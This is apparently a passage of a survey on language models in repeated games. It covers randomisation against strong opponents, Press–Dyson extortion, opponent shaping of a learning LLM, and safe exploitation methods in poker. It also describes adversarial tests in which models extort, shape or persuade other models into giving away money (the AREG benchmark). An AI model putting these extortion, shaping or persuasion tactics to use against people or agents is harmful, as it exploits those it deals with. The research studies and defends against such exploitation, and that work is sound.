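Ideally, a player would randomise against strong opponents and exploit weak ones. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) tested whether language models make this distinction, using a horse-racing game instead of rock-paper-scissors. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races one per round, using each horse once. The faster horse earns a point, and equally fast horses split it. Choosing at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy for both players.

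A player that follows a predictable order can lose badly. If it races its horses from fastest to slowest, an opponent can send its own slowest horse against the player's fastest, then win the other six rounds by using a horse one step faster than the player's each time.

Yang gave each model a randomly chosen horse before every round, which it could use or ignore, so the models didn't have to generate random numbers themselves. To measure how often a model followed the suggestion, Yang compared the probability of its choices under the assumption that it usually followed the suggestion with their probability under the assumption that it ignored it. In the first round, choosing the suggested horse multiplies the odds of the first assumption over the second by 4.6, and choosing a different horse multiplies them by 0.4.

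Each of five models played ten seven-round tournaments against every model, including a copy of itself. Yang classed GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as strong, and GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro as weak. The stronger models generally beat the weaker ones. Doubao kept using its fastest horse early, even after losing.

The weaker models mostly ignored the random suggestions, whatever the prompt. The stronger models often followed the suggestions when playing each other, mainly when the prompt stated that random choice was an equilibrium. When playing weaker models, the stronger models chose their own moves and won. When the prompt described the game as a contest of clever tactics, the stronger models sometimes stopped randomising too. In one such match, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium, then decided that the right strategy might be more complicated.

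This is limited evidence that some models can adapt to their opponent. Ten tournaments per pair is a small sample, and a model that ignores the random suggestion could be exploiting its opponent or following a habit. The wins against weaker models make exploitation more plausible in those matches. The models' use of the hint shows that they could carry out an equilibrium strategy, which is easier than finding one themselves.

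### What each pattern of play wins and risks

The players in these studies mostly became predictable, stayed close to equilibrium or tried to exploit the opponent in return. Simple examples of all three show the differences in average points per round, leaving out the first few rounds:

| Player | Bot that always plays rock | Bot that counts stay, up and down | Bot that tracks the last two moves |
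|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable: cycles through rock, paper and scissors | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Near equilibrium: mixes evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploits in return: follows the schedule that beats the counting bot | 0 | +0.67 | −0.78 |

The predictable player loses every round here to either prediction bot. A habit can help against an opponent that happens to be vulnerable to it, but an adaptive opponent will learn it. In Wang and colleagues' matches, people and gpt-oss-120B probably came closest to losing this way, since they won less than a third of their rounds against the two hardest prediction bots.

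Even mixing is the safest choice, but it gains nothing against any of the three bots. The model with the string prompt played this way by design. The stronger models in Wang and colleagues' experiment won about as often as an even mixer would against the hardest bots, but this doesn't show that they mixed evenly. Their fitted programs still forecast the opponent's moves, and a different bot might have found a pattern in their choices.

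Exploiting the bot in return wins the most when the player has identified it correctly. If the player is unsure which of the two prediction bots it faces, the schedule has a positive expected payoff only when the probability of facing the counting bot is above 54%. In a long match, the player can check its guess during play. Against the counting bot, it should win the first two rounds in every group of three. If it ties or loses one of those rounds, it has misjudged the opponent and can switch to choosing each move at random with equal probability.

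An opponent could set a trap by imitating the counting bot and then changing its play. The player would notice the change within two rounds, and the opponent would have lost 2/3 of a point per round while setting the trap. Some algorithms provide a formal guarantee by budgeting possible losses against earlier gains. None of the language models in these studies had such a rule, so their safety depended on how well they judged the opponent.

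## Prisoner's dilemmas and bargaining against an opponent that shapes play

In a prisoner's dilemma or a negotiation, an adversary can keep most of the gains while leaving the AI player better off than in equilibrium. It can do this by rewarding cooperation just enough that the AI player continues to cooperate, without having to predict the AI player's next move.

Unless stated otherwise, the prisoner's dilemma below has the same payoffs as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one side defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. A long match with no known end can have other equilibria besides mutual defection, including mutual cooperation and many uneven divisions of the payoffs. The adversary's gain therefore depends on which outcome it is measured against.

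### Extortion strategies

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012) that one side can force a linear relation between the two average payoffs. An extortion strategy forces this one:

adversary's average − 1 = χ × (AI player's average − 1)

The number χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the adversary gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point the AI player gains above it.

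The adversary needs to remember only the last round. Its probability of cooperating starts at 1 if it cooperated in that round and 0 if it defected, and it then adjusts that probability using the round's payoffs. In Press and Dyson's example with χ = 3, the adjustment is the number in the fourth column divided by 26.

| Last round | Adversary's payoff − 1 | AI player's payoff − 1 | Adversary's figure − 3 × AI player's | Probability that the adversary cooperates next |
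|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 0.85 |
| Only the adversary cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.50 |
| Only the AI player cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 = 0.27 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof uses the fact that, over a long match, the adversary's rate of cooperation is the same whether the count starts at round one or round two, so the adjustments must average zero. Their average is also [(adversary's average − 1) − 3 × (AI player's average − 1)] / 26. Therefore, adversary's average − 1 = 3 × (AI player's average − 1), whatever the AI player does. In a match of N rounds, the two sides of this equation can differ by at most 26/N in expectation, or about 0.09 after 300 rounds.

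The AI player can still choose where on the line the match ends up. If it always defects, the adversary soon defects permanently and both average 1. If it always cooperates, the adversary cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The AI player then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, the most it can get, and the adversary averages 3.73. An AI player that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own long-run average will tend towards full cooperation, and each increase in its average raises the adversary's by three times as much.

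Both players score higher than they would under mutual defection, the adversary by 2.73 a round and the AI player by 0.91. Compared with mutual cooperation, the adversary gains 0.73 a round and the AI player loses 1.09, and only this comparison makes the result look like exploitation.

A no-regret learner would avoid extortion, but only because it defects in nearly every round of a prisoner's dilemma. An AI player can be extorted only if it accounts for how its cooperation affects the adversary's later play.

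### Refusing to yield

An AI player that refuses to cooperate with an extortioner gives up 0.91 a round but deprives the extortioner of 2.73. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An extortioner that expects a refusal does better to offer fairer terms.

If refusal persuades the adversary to switch to full cooperation, the AI player earns 3 a round instead of 1.91. At least 50 rounds of mutual cooperation are then needed to make up for 60 rounds of refusal. Against a program that can't change its strategy, refusal only reduces the AI player's earnings. Refusal also fails if the adversary believes that the AI player will eventually give in. Two extortioners playing each other both end up with 1 a round.

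Whether a language model would yield depends on its policy. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked five models what they would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, with the moves labelled by neutral letters. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after it had cooperated and the other side had defected, while GPT-4o defected after every outcome except mutual cooperation.

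These cooperation rates determine how the strategies would do against any opponent. The table gives the average payoffs for four of them in endless matches against the extortioner above and an opponent that always defects.

| Model | Extortioner earns | Model earns | Constant defector earns | Model earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.91 | 1.64 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.83 | 1.61 | 2.72 | 0.57 |
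| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 1.30 | 2.18 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An adversary that cooperated would earn 3 from any of these models, at least as much as it would earn through extortion or constant defection. This agrees with Pal and colleagues' finding that all five strategies are Nash equilibria in an endless match, meaning that no opponent can earn more from the model than a copy of it would.

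That property removes the adversary's incentive to exploit the model, but it doesn't protect the model's own payoff. If the adversary always defects, Claude earns 2.5 points a round less than under mutual cooperation, while the adversary loses nothing. If the match has a 1% chance of ending after each round, Claude's strategy is no longer an equilibrium, although a constant defector would gain only about 0.01 points a round over mutual cooperation.

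When Pal and colleagues told the models that a match would last exactly ten rounds, every model except GPT-5 cooperated throughout, even in the last round, when their opponents could no longer retaliate. GPT-5 defected in the last round and so beat each of the other models by 32 points to 27.

The prompt can change these results. All five models defected almost every time when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, and Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini did nearly the same when told to maximise their own points. Neither an extortioner nor an honest partner would score much above 1 against a model with those instructions.

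### Training an agent to change what another learns

An extortioner uses a fixed rule and relies on the AI player to adapt to it. Opponent shaping goes further by training an agent to take account of how its moves change the other side's learning. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters x to raise its payoff V(x, y), treating the other side's parameters y as fixed. A shaper instead tries to raise:

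V(x, y + Δy)

Here Δy is the other side's next learning step, which depends on what the shaper does now. An early method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), calculates that step directly. The calculation requires the other side's learning rule and covers only one step. In later "model-free" methods, the shaper learns how its play affects the other side's learning by playing against a learner for many episodes.

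Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the model-free approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, which answered with a single token and no reasoning. Training went as follows:

1. The two models play 20 rounds of a two-move game, with five matches running side by side.
2. The AI player, which the researchers call a naive learner, updates its parameters to increase its payoff in those 20 rounds.
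3. The models repeat this until they have played five episodes, or 100 rounds in each match.
4. Only then does the shaper update its parameters, to increase its total payoff over all five episodes.

The shaper can therefore learn to accept a poor result in one episode if this lets it win more from the naive learner later. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of every outcome across episodes. The naive learner is given only the rules and the last round's moves. Neither has access to the other's parameters.

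The researchers trained each pair for 200 to 300 updates, then had it play 100 matches of 20 rounds. As a baseline, they trained pairs of naive learners in the same way. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector got 4 instead of 5. In chicken, both players get 2 if they both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. The table shows average payoffs per round.

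| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

### What the shaper exploited in each game

The prisoner's dilemma result is more extreme than extortion. An AI player can guarantee itself at least 1 a round by defecting, and with these payoffs, an adversary can earn at most 3.67 a round against a player that gets at least 1. The shaper earned more than that because the naive learner kept cooperating while the shaper defected in nearly every round.

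The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the naive learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. When the naive learner was less cooperative at the start, the shaper kept cooperating for longer.

In matching pennies, the naive learner lost nearly every round. The shaper won equally often on heads and on tails, so the naive learner would have earned about zero by playing either move every round against the same shaper moves. Its regret was therefore about 0.99 a round, and a no-regret learner can't do that badly in a long match. Proximal policy optimisation, the standard reinforcement-learning method used here, can thus leave a player far more exploitable than algorithms with regret guarantees would.

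The chicken result is different because the naive learner made no mistake. Swerving is the best response to a shaper that goes straight, and the resulting payoffs, 3 for the shaper and 1 for the learner, are equilibrium payoffs. Two naive learners also ended up with one player swerving and the other going straight, but which player swerved varied from run to run, so both averaged 2. The shaper consistently got the equilibrium it preferred, which gave it 0.98 a round more than that average but no more than the equilibrium payoff.

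Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper's extra information could explain its success. They gave one naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode and trained it in the ordinary way. This learner gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it averaged 2.60, but its average fell to 1.00 when different action labels changed how the other learner initially played. A shaper succeeded even with those labels.

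The results also held against naive learners that began by choosing a given move about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Rewriting the prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt listed the payoffs in a table, the shaper's average in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the naive learner's rose to 0.53.

These figures may not reflect what an ordinary deployed model would lose. The researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and sometimes for each opponent. In matching pennies, they also slowed the naive learner's learning, because with the usual settings it settled on predictable play even without a shaper. The experiments covered only one small model and two-move games with no conversation. This kind of shaping also needs a target that updates its parameters using the matches, and many deployed models stay fixed while they play, so it is most relevant to models that keep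 training on their interactions.

The same training can help both sides, depending on the shaper's rewards. In a stag hunt, two players get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets 0. Hunting hare is safer but pays less. Two naive learners averaged 1.30 each because 90% of runs settled on hare. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In another experiment, raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to 6 increased the naive learner's average from 1.00 to 2.86.

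### When reasoning players approach equilibrium

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves a more reassuring result. Players who learn from the history and respond well to what they have learned eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even without special training.

The theorem treats a language model as a player that has a list of strategies its opponent might be using and assigns each a probability. After every round, the player updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, draws one strategy at random according to them, and plays the best response to that strategy. This is less demanding than responding to the whole list at once, and Kang argues that it is closer to how language models choose.

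A player that draws one strategy from its list loses little when it is nearly certain of one of them. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected loss compared with the best response to the whole list is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. That probability is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18 when two strategies have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and about 0.02 when they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

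For these players, the proof needs several assumptions:

- Every player in the game learns and responds this way.
- Each player's list is finite and includes the strategy its opponent is really using.
- As the match goes on, each player becomes almost certain of the opponent's true strategy, or of others that would make no difference to its own best plan.
- At least one player could announce a single move, let the other side best respond, and still earn as much as the opponent could hold it to in a single round.

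The last assumption excludes rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, because anyone who announces a move in those games loses. So the theorem doesn't cover the games where other studies found language models easiest to exploit.

Under these assumptions, for any margin ε, play almost surely reaches a round after which it stays within ε of an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Kang extends the result to players who don't know the payoffs in advance and see only their own noisy rewards. A simpler player that predicts only the next move and responds to it can approach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but it generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

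Kang tested these predictions by having copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and reports that the results matched the theory. In the full version, a program prompted the model to pick the opponent's strategy from a short list, then calculated the best reply. That is weaker evidence about how the model would play given only the rules and the history. Sobotka and colleagues' models, for example, often failed to act on the estimates recovered from their own activations.

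### Why self-play doesn't limit an adversary's winnings

In self-play, the opponent learns in the same way as the AI player, but an adversary has no reason to do so. It can use a strategy missing from the AI player's list of possible opponent strategies, such as copying the AI player's last move for 200 rounds and then defecting. If the list includes copying but not the switch to defection, the AI player will become more confident in the mistaken belief that the adversary always copies, until the adversary starts defecting.

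Even if the list contains the adversary's strategy, learning it correctly may not help. Suppose the adversary is the extortioner with χ = 3. A patient AI player that identifies the strategy and best responds to it will cooperate in every round, averaging 1.91 while the adversary averages 3.73. This part of Kang's argument applies to one player at a time, so it doesn't require the extortioner to be a reasonable learner too. The AI player is worth extorting because it can learn and best respond. The simpler player that looks only one move ahead would defect, and both sides would average 1.

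Even convergence to equilibrium wouldn't rule out such an uneven result. In a long match between patient players, a division that gives each side more than 1 can be an equilibrium if both expect to be punished for departing from it. The adversary could therefore take most of the gains, and neither player would profit by changing strategy.

The theorem also sets no limit on the number of rounds before play settles. An adversary could win heavily in the first 300 rounds of an endless match without contradicting it. A limit on exploitability would have to hold for every adversary and every match length, as the regret bound for Hedge does in zero-sum games.

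### Negotiators compared with equilibrium

In negotiation, an adversary can also use language to make offers, claims and threats. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* tests language models in auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough that a Nash equilibrium can be calculated. It compares the outcomes with that equilibrium and with results against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way to strategic pressure and often reached inefficient outcomes.

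They were also vulnerable to anchoring, in which an opening number pulls the final agreement towards it. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found strong anchoring effects in frontier models too, and argues that larger models don't automatically lose such biases. It also found that different models settled into different negotiating styles.

Equilibrium is a useful benchmark in an auction. If two bidders have values drawn uniformly between $0 and $100 and the winner pays its own bid, each should bid half its value in equilibrium. A model with a value of $80 that bids $60 instead of $40 wins more often but earns less on average, and the seller gets the extra money.

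In a public goods game, players who depart from equilibrium can end up better off than in equilibrium even when an adversary takes advantage of them. Suppose four players each have $10, and every dollar put into a common pot becomes $1.60, shared equally. A contributor gets back only 40 cents of each dollar, so in equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone keeps $10. If three players contribute everything and an adversary contributes nothing, the contributors end up with $12 each and the adversary with $22. If only one player contributes its $10, it ends up with $4 and the other three with $14 each. A total that combined these cases wouldn't show whether the model had been exploited or had cooperated successfully.

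### Persuading a model to give money away

The Adversarial Resource Extraction Game (AREG) uses a simpler benchmark, the share of the AI player's money that the adversary takes. In *AREG*, Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) gave the AI player $100, described as lottery winnings, and told it to act as a savvy consumer and keep as much as possible. The adversary, acting as a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, had up to ten messages to get the money and couldn't see how much the AI player had left.

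The game is zero-sum, and the AI player can always refuse, so it should lose nothing in equilibrium. The language model Grok 4.1 Fast judged the conversations and counted only immediate, unconditional payments, such as "Here is $20", and not promises to pay later. Grok was also a contestant, but a manual check of 45 conversations found no errors in its accounting.

Eight models played each other five times in each role, for a total of 280 games. Each model had separate ratings for attack and defence. Each rating started at 1,500 and rose when the model did better than expected from its own rating and its opponent's.

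| Model | Attack rating | Defence rating | Games in which it gave nothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,392 | 1,694 | 65.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,390 | 1,646 | 42.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,415 | 1,644 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,405 | 1,620 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,428 | 1,609 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1,393 | 1,600 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 Next | 1,354 | 1,550 | 8.6 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1,357 | 1,502 | 5.7 |

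In the same tournament, according to slides by Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim (2026), the best attacker, DeepSeek V3.2, took as much as 65% of the money from Mixtral, while the best defender, GPT-5.2, lost no more than 10% to any attacker on average.

All eight models had higher ratings for defence than for attack, which Sakhawat and Sadab interpret as an advantage for the defender. But a defender could have kept everything by refusing, and even GPT-5.2 gave something away in about a third of its games.

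The correlation between models' attack and defence rankings was only 0.33, and Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that persuading and resisting persuasion are largely separate abilities. The best attacker ranked fifth in defence and the best defender ranked fifth in attack, which fits that conclusion, but eight models are too few to establish it. The result is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8 (p = 0.42). Using the ratings instead of the rankings gives a correlation of about 0.63, largely because Qwen3 and Mixtral were weakest at both. The safer conclusion is that a model's success as an attacker is a poor substitute for testing its defence.

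In the conversations, defenders that asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more money (correlation 0.38), while explicit refusals were weakly and negatively correlated with success (−0.14). This doesn't show that refusing is harmful, since a model may refuse more often when an attacker presses harder.

A similar problem affects the finding that attackers who obtained three or more separate payments took an average of 61% of the money, compared with 22% for those who made a single request. An attacker can obtain three payments only if the defender agrees three times, so the larger total partly reflects which defender the attacker faced. Asking for small amounts may work better, but to test this, an experiment would have to assign the tactic to attackers at random.

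The lottery story may also have encouraged spending that had little to do with persuasion, because a consumer with $100 to spare might reasonably buy something or give to charity. But these attackers, though able to react during a conversation, had no training against a particular defender. An adversary that practised against GPT-5.2 and kept what worked might take more than 10%.

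## Exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

An AI player that always plays an equilibrium strategy is safe, but it may win little or nothing from a weak opponent. To win more, it has to estimate how the opponent plays and respond to that estimate. This makes the AI player predictable, and a deceptive opponent can influence the estimate.

### How an opponent can teach a false model

Suppose an AI player mixes evenly for 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors while it watches its opponent. From then on, it always plays the best response to the opponent's past moves. An opponent that knows this plays rock for the first 30 rounds, and breaks even on average in those rounds because the AI player is mixing evenly.

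In round 31 the AI player switches to paper, and the adversary switches to scissors. After m rounds of scissors, paper would have earned 30 − m against all of the adversary's moves so far, and rock would have earned m. The AI player therefore keeps playing paper until m reaches 15, and the adversary wins 15 rounds in a row. The adversary can keep tracking these totals to predict most of the AI player's later moves too.

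Watching for longer makes this worse. After 60 rounds of rock, the AI player would lose 30 rounds before it changed its mind.

An opponent may change its play without having planned to deceive. Ganzfried and Sun mention a poker player who looks cautious by chance, notices this and becomes more aggressive.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studied one way to exploit an opponent in repeated games while limiting the risk of being exploited in return. As Milec and colleagues summarise it, the player tracks the profit it has made from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that amount.

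To see how such a budget works, suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, pebble, which ties with rock and loses to both paper and scissors. Pebble is never better than rock. Against an even mix of rock, paper and scissors, it loses 2/3 of a point on average, so one pebble from the opponent gives the AI player a budget of 2/3 of a point.

The AI player can now bet on another pebble by playing paper and scissors half the time each. This beats pebble every time, but loses 0.5 a round on average to an opponent that plays scissors. If the opponent plays pebble again, the budget rises to 1.67. If the opponent then plays scissors three times, the budget falls to 0.17, which is too small to cover another expected loss of 0.5. The AI player then has to return to the even mix or move only slightly away from it. Because the budget equals the AI player's total expected winnings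 and never goes below zero, no opponent can expect to finish ahead.

The budget of points that the AI player can risk has to be based on expected winnings, because actual winnings include luck. An AI player that mixes its moves evenly is often ahead by chance, and an adversary could profit if the AI player started risking those points.

This method cannot exploit an opponent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The even mix earns zero against every move, so the budget stays at zero and the AI player has to keep mixing evenly, even against an opponent that always plays rock. The method needs a game with moves like pebble, which lose to an equilibrium strategy. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Best of Both Worlds* that Ganzfried and Sandholm do not prove how much their algorithms will win.

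In large games, nobody knows the exact equilibrium from which to measure the budget. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in a paper also called *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, note that existing methods therefore don't scale to no-limit Texas hold'em. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict for such games, since even a program that doesn't try to exploit anyone will be somewhat exploitable.

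### Allowing for a wrong model

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced the restricted Nash response, which doesn't depend on earlier winnings. The player assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays freely, knowing how the player will respond. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is the restricted Nash response. In a zero-sum game whose equilibrium value is zero, it maximises:

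p × winnings against the model − (1 − p) × exploitability

If the model is an opponent that always plays rock, this gives three possible answers:

| p | AI player's strategy | Wins per round if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Mix evenly | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

At p = 0.5, for example, the mixture of rock and paper is worth 0.5 × 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17. Always playing paper is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same as mixing evenly.

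The mixture works well because rock protects the AI player if the opponent switches to scissors. A simpler compromise is to play paper two thirds of the time and choose evenly among all three moves in the remaining rounds. That also wins 0.67 a round from an opponent that always plays rock, but its exploitability is 0.67, twice that of the mixture.

Exploiting a smaller weakness requires more confidence in the model. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to rock, paper and scissors, the AI player should deviate from the even mix only when p is above 2/3, and play paper every time only when p is above 5/6.

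Poker offers many more intermediate strategies. According to Ganzfried and Sun, a player that sets p to a value such as 0.95 or 0.99 can win nearly as much as one that plays a full best response, while being much less exploitable. They also object that the method is too cautious in preparing for an opponent that knows exactly how to beat the player. If the model of the opponent is fairly reliable, they would rather prepare for opponents that differ slightly from it.

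With a single value of p, a program relies equally on every part of its opponent model. But a poker program may have seen its opponent respond to a small bet 500 times and to an all-in bet only three times. Data-biased responses set p separately for each decision point, so the program could rely heavily on the model after a small bet and hardly at all after an all-in bet.

These calculations become difficult in large games, where programs search only a few moves ahead. Existing methods assume that the opponent plays perfectly beyond those moves, so they can't exploit its later mistakes. Milec and colleagues' method gives each player a short list of complete strategies at the point where the search stops, then replaces the opponent's list with the model of that opponent. In poker and battleship, this more than doubled the winnings from opponents that made late mistakes.

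### Checking a strategy before using it

Choosing p doesn't directly limit what the AI player can lose, because the same p can give a safe strategy with one model and an exploitable one with another. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, add a limit by calculating the exploitability of each strategy before the program uses it. Their program starts with an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders at set points in the match:

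1. It groups similar decisions, such as those with the same card when facing a bet, and counts the opponent's actions in each group.
2. It looks for actions whose frequency is clearly more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The confidence intervals allow for repeated checks during the match.
3. It builds a cautious model that assumes the smallest deviation consistent with each interval.
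4. It calculates a restricted response at several values of p.
5. It calculates the exact best response to each candidate strategy. What that best response would win above the equilibrium value is the candidate's certificate.
6. It uses a candidate only if its certificate is within a budget chosen in advance, and raises p by at most two steps at a time.

By the definition of exploitability, no adversary can expect to win more than the certificate in any hand, even if it knows the program's strategy and the model is completely wrong. But the budget applies to every hand, regardless of what the opponent has given away. At 0.15 chips a hand, it permits an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands.

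The main tests used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. The program played ten 800-hand matches against each of 24 fixed opponents. Some opponents made one or two obvious mistakes, while others deviated slightly throughout the game. The table gives the average expected gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the hands.

| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability of any strategy used |
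|---|---|---|
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Blend of equilibrium play and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Full best response only after test bets have made money | 0.034 | Not certified |

Their method won only about 18% of what it could have won with full knowledge. It did slightly better than keeping p at 0.5, which happened to stay within the budget here. In a smaller comparison, fixing p at 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248. The certificate therefore improves safety more than winnings.

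When Li and Huang repeated the tests in two other games, the method gained 0.181 a hand in a small version of Liar's Dice, but only 0.008 in Leduc with five card ranks. The main obstacle was collecting enough evidence. In ordinary Leduc, the method acted against only one of the 12 opponents with slight deviations after 800 hands, but against seven after 5,000. In the larger Leduc game, a best response would have won at least 1.3 chips a hand from three opponents with obvious mistakes. The method won nothing extra from them because the situation where they made those mistakes came up too rarely.

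They also tested opponents that changed their play in Leduc:

- One calculated a new best response whenever the program changed its strategy. The program's largest expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips, exactly its certificate for that hand. Without a budget, it lost an average of 1.79.
- Another began with an obvious weakness, then played a best response once the program tried to exploit it. This cost the program an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.
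- A third played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before developing a weakness. The program noticed too late and kept to its equilibrium strategy.

The adversary still made a small profit by faking a weakness. Preventing that entirely would require a rule like Ganzfried and Sandholm's, under which a player risks only its earlier gains.

The certificate took 0.003 seconds to calculate in Leduc, compared with 6.6 seconds for the strategy. But calculating it requires searching the whole game, which is impossible in no-limit Texas hold'em. Local best response could test a strategy there, but it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so it can't certify that the strategy is safe.

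### Limited losses and long-run winnings

Müller and colleagues have a different solution for games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent may never make a mistake that pays an even mixer. Their algorithm accepts a small initial loss. It combines two guarantees for symmetric zero-sum games, in which the two sides have the same moves and the equilibrium value is zero. With payoffs scaled to a range of 0 to 1:

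- The player's total expected loss is at most 1, however long the match lasts and whatever the opponent does.
- Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so it wins steadily in a long match if some fixed strategy would do so.

On the usual scale of −1 to +1, the first guarantee limits the loss in rock-paper-scissors to 2 points. The bound for Hedge in a 300-round match is 25.7 points.

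The algorithm mostly plays the equilibrium strategy, but gives a small weight to a learning algorithm. When its estimates suggest that another strategy would have done much better than equilibrium, it starts a new phase by restarting the learner with double the weight. It can lose up to 1 relative to equilibrium in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. But it leaves each phase only after an estimated gain at least as large as that phase's possible loss. By the start of the third phase it has gained at least 3, so losing 4 would leave it at most 1 behind equilibrium.

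The player sees only the payoff of the move it made, so it has to try every move sometimes. The full result therefore requires the equilibrium to use every move, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the equilibrium leaves some moves out, the algorithm can ignore them and still limit its losses, but it may miss chances to win by playing them.

The guarantee of winnings is weak in short matches. For 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the proof allows a regret of about 312 points in a single phase. An opponent that always plays rock can lose at most 300 points, so the proof doesn't guarantee any winnings from it, though the algorithm may do better in practice. The guarantee of steady winnings also assumes that the opponent's moves don't depend on the player's, while the limit on losses also holds against adaptive opponents.

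### Learning to recognise weak opponents

A program can also learn from experience when to depart from equilibrium. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) built a poker program that reads a record of all previous hands against its current opponent. They trained it against strong versions of itself, a wider selection of its older versions and deliberately weak players.

They tested it on Leduc and on Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one of three cards and can make a single bet. The table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds. New opponents are ones the program hadn't met in training. The last column shows the average a player would win by using the best response to each opponent.

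| Game and opponents | AlphaExploitem | Same program without the record | Equilibrium strategy | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, familiar | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |

Access to the record roughly doubled the program's winnings in Leduc and raised them more in Kuhn. The program also won about 60% of what it could have won from new Leduc opponents, so it had learned more than how to recognise the opponents it had practised against.

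Murgoci and colleagues' evidence of safety is much weaker. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. But an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, and the researchers did not calculate or train a best response to the program.

None of the test opponents responded to the program's play, although one switched between two styles every 50 hands. The program did play against older versions of itself that could read the record, so it had some practice against adaptive opponents. That isn't the same as facing an adversary that has learned how the program reads the record and deliberately creates a misleading one.

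### Training language models against exploiters

Language models that exploit simple bots can do well without any rule that limits their losses. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) changed the training reward to try to make two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, harder to exploit.

The models first learned to imitate examples written by rule-based players. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for:

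own payoff − penalty for being exploited − penalty for collusion − penalty for harm to others

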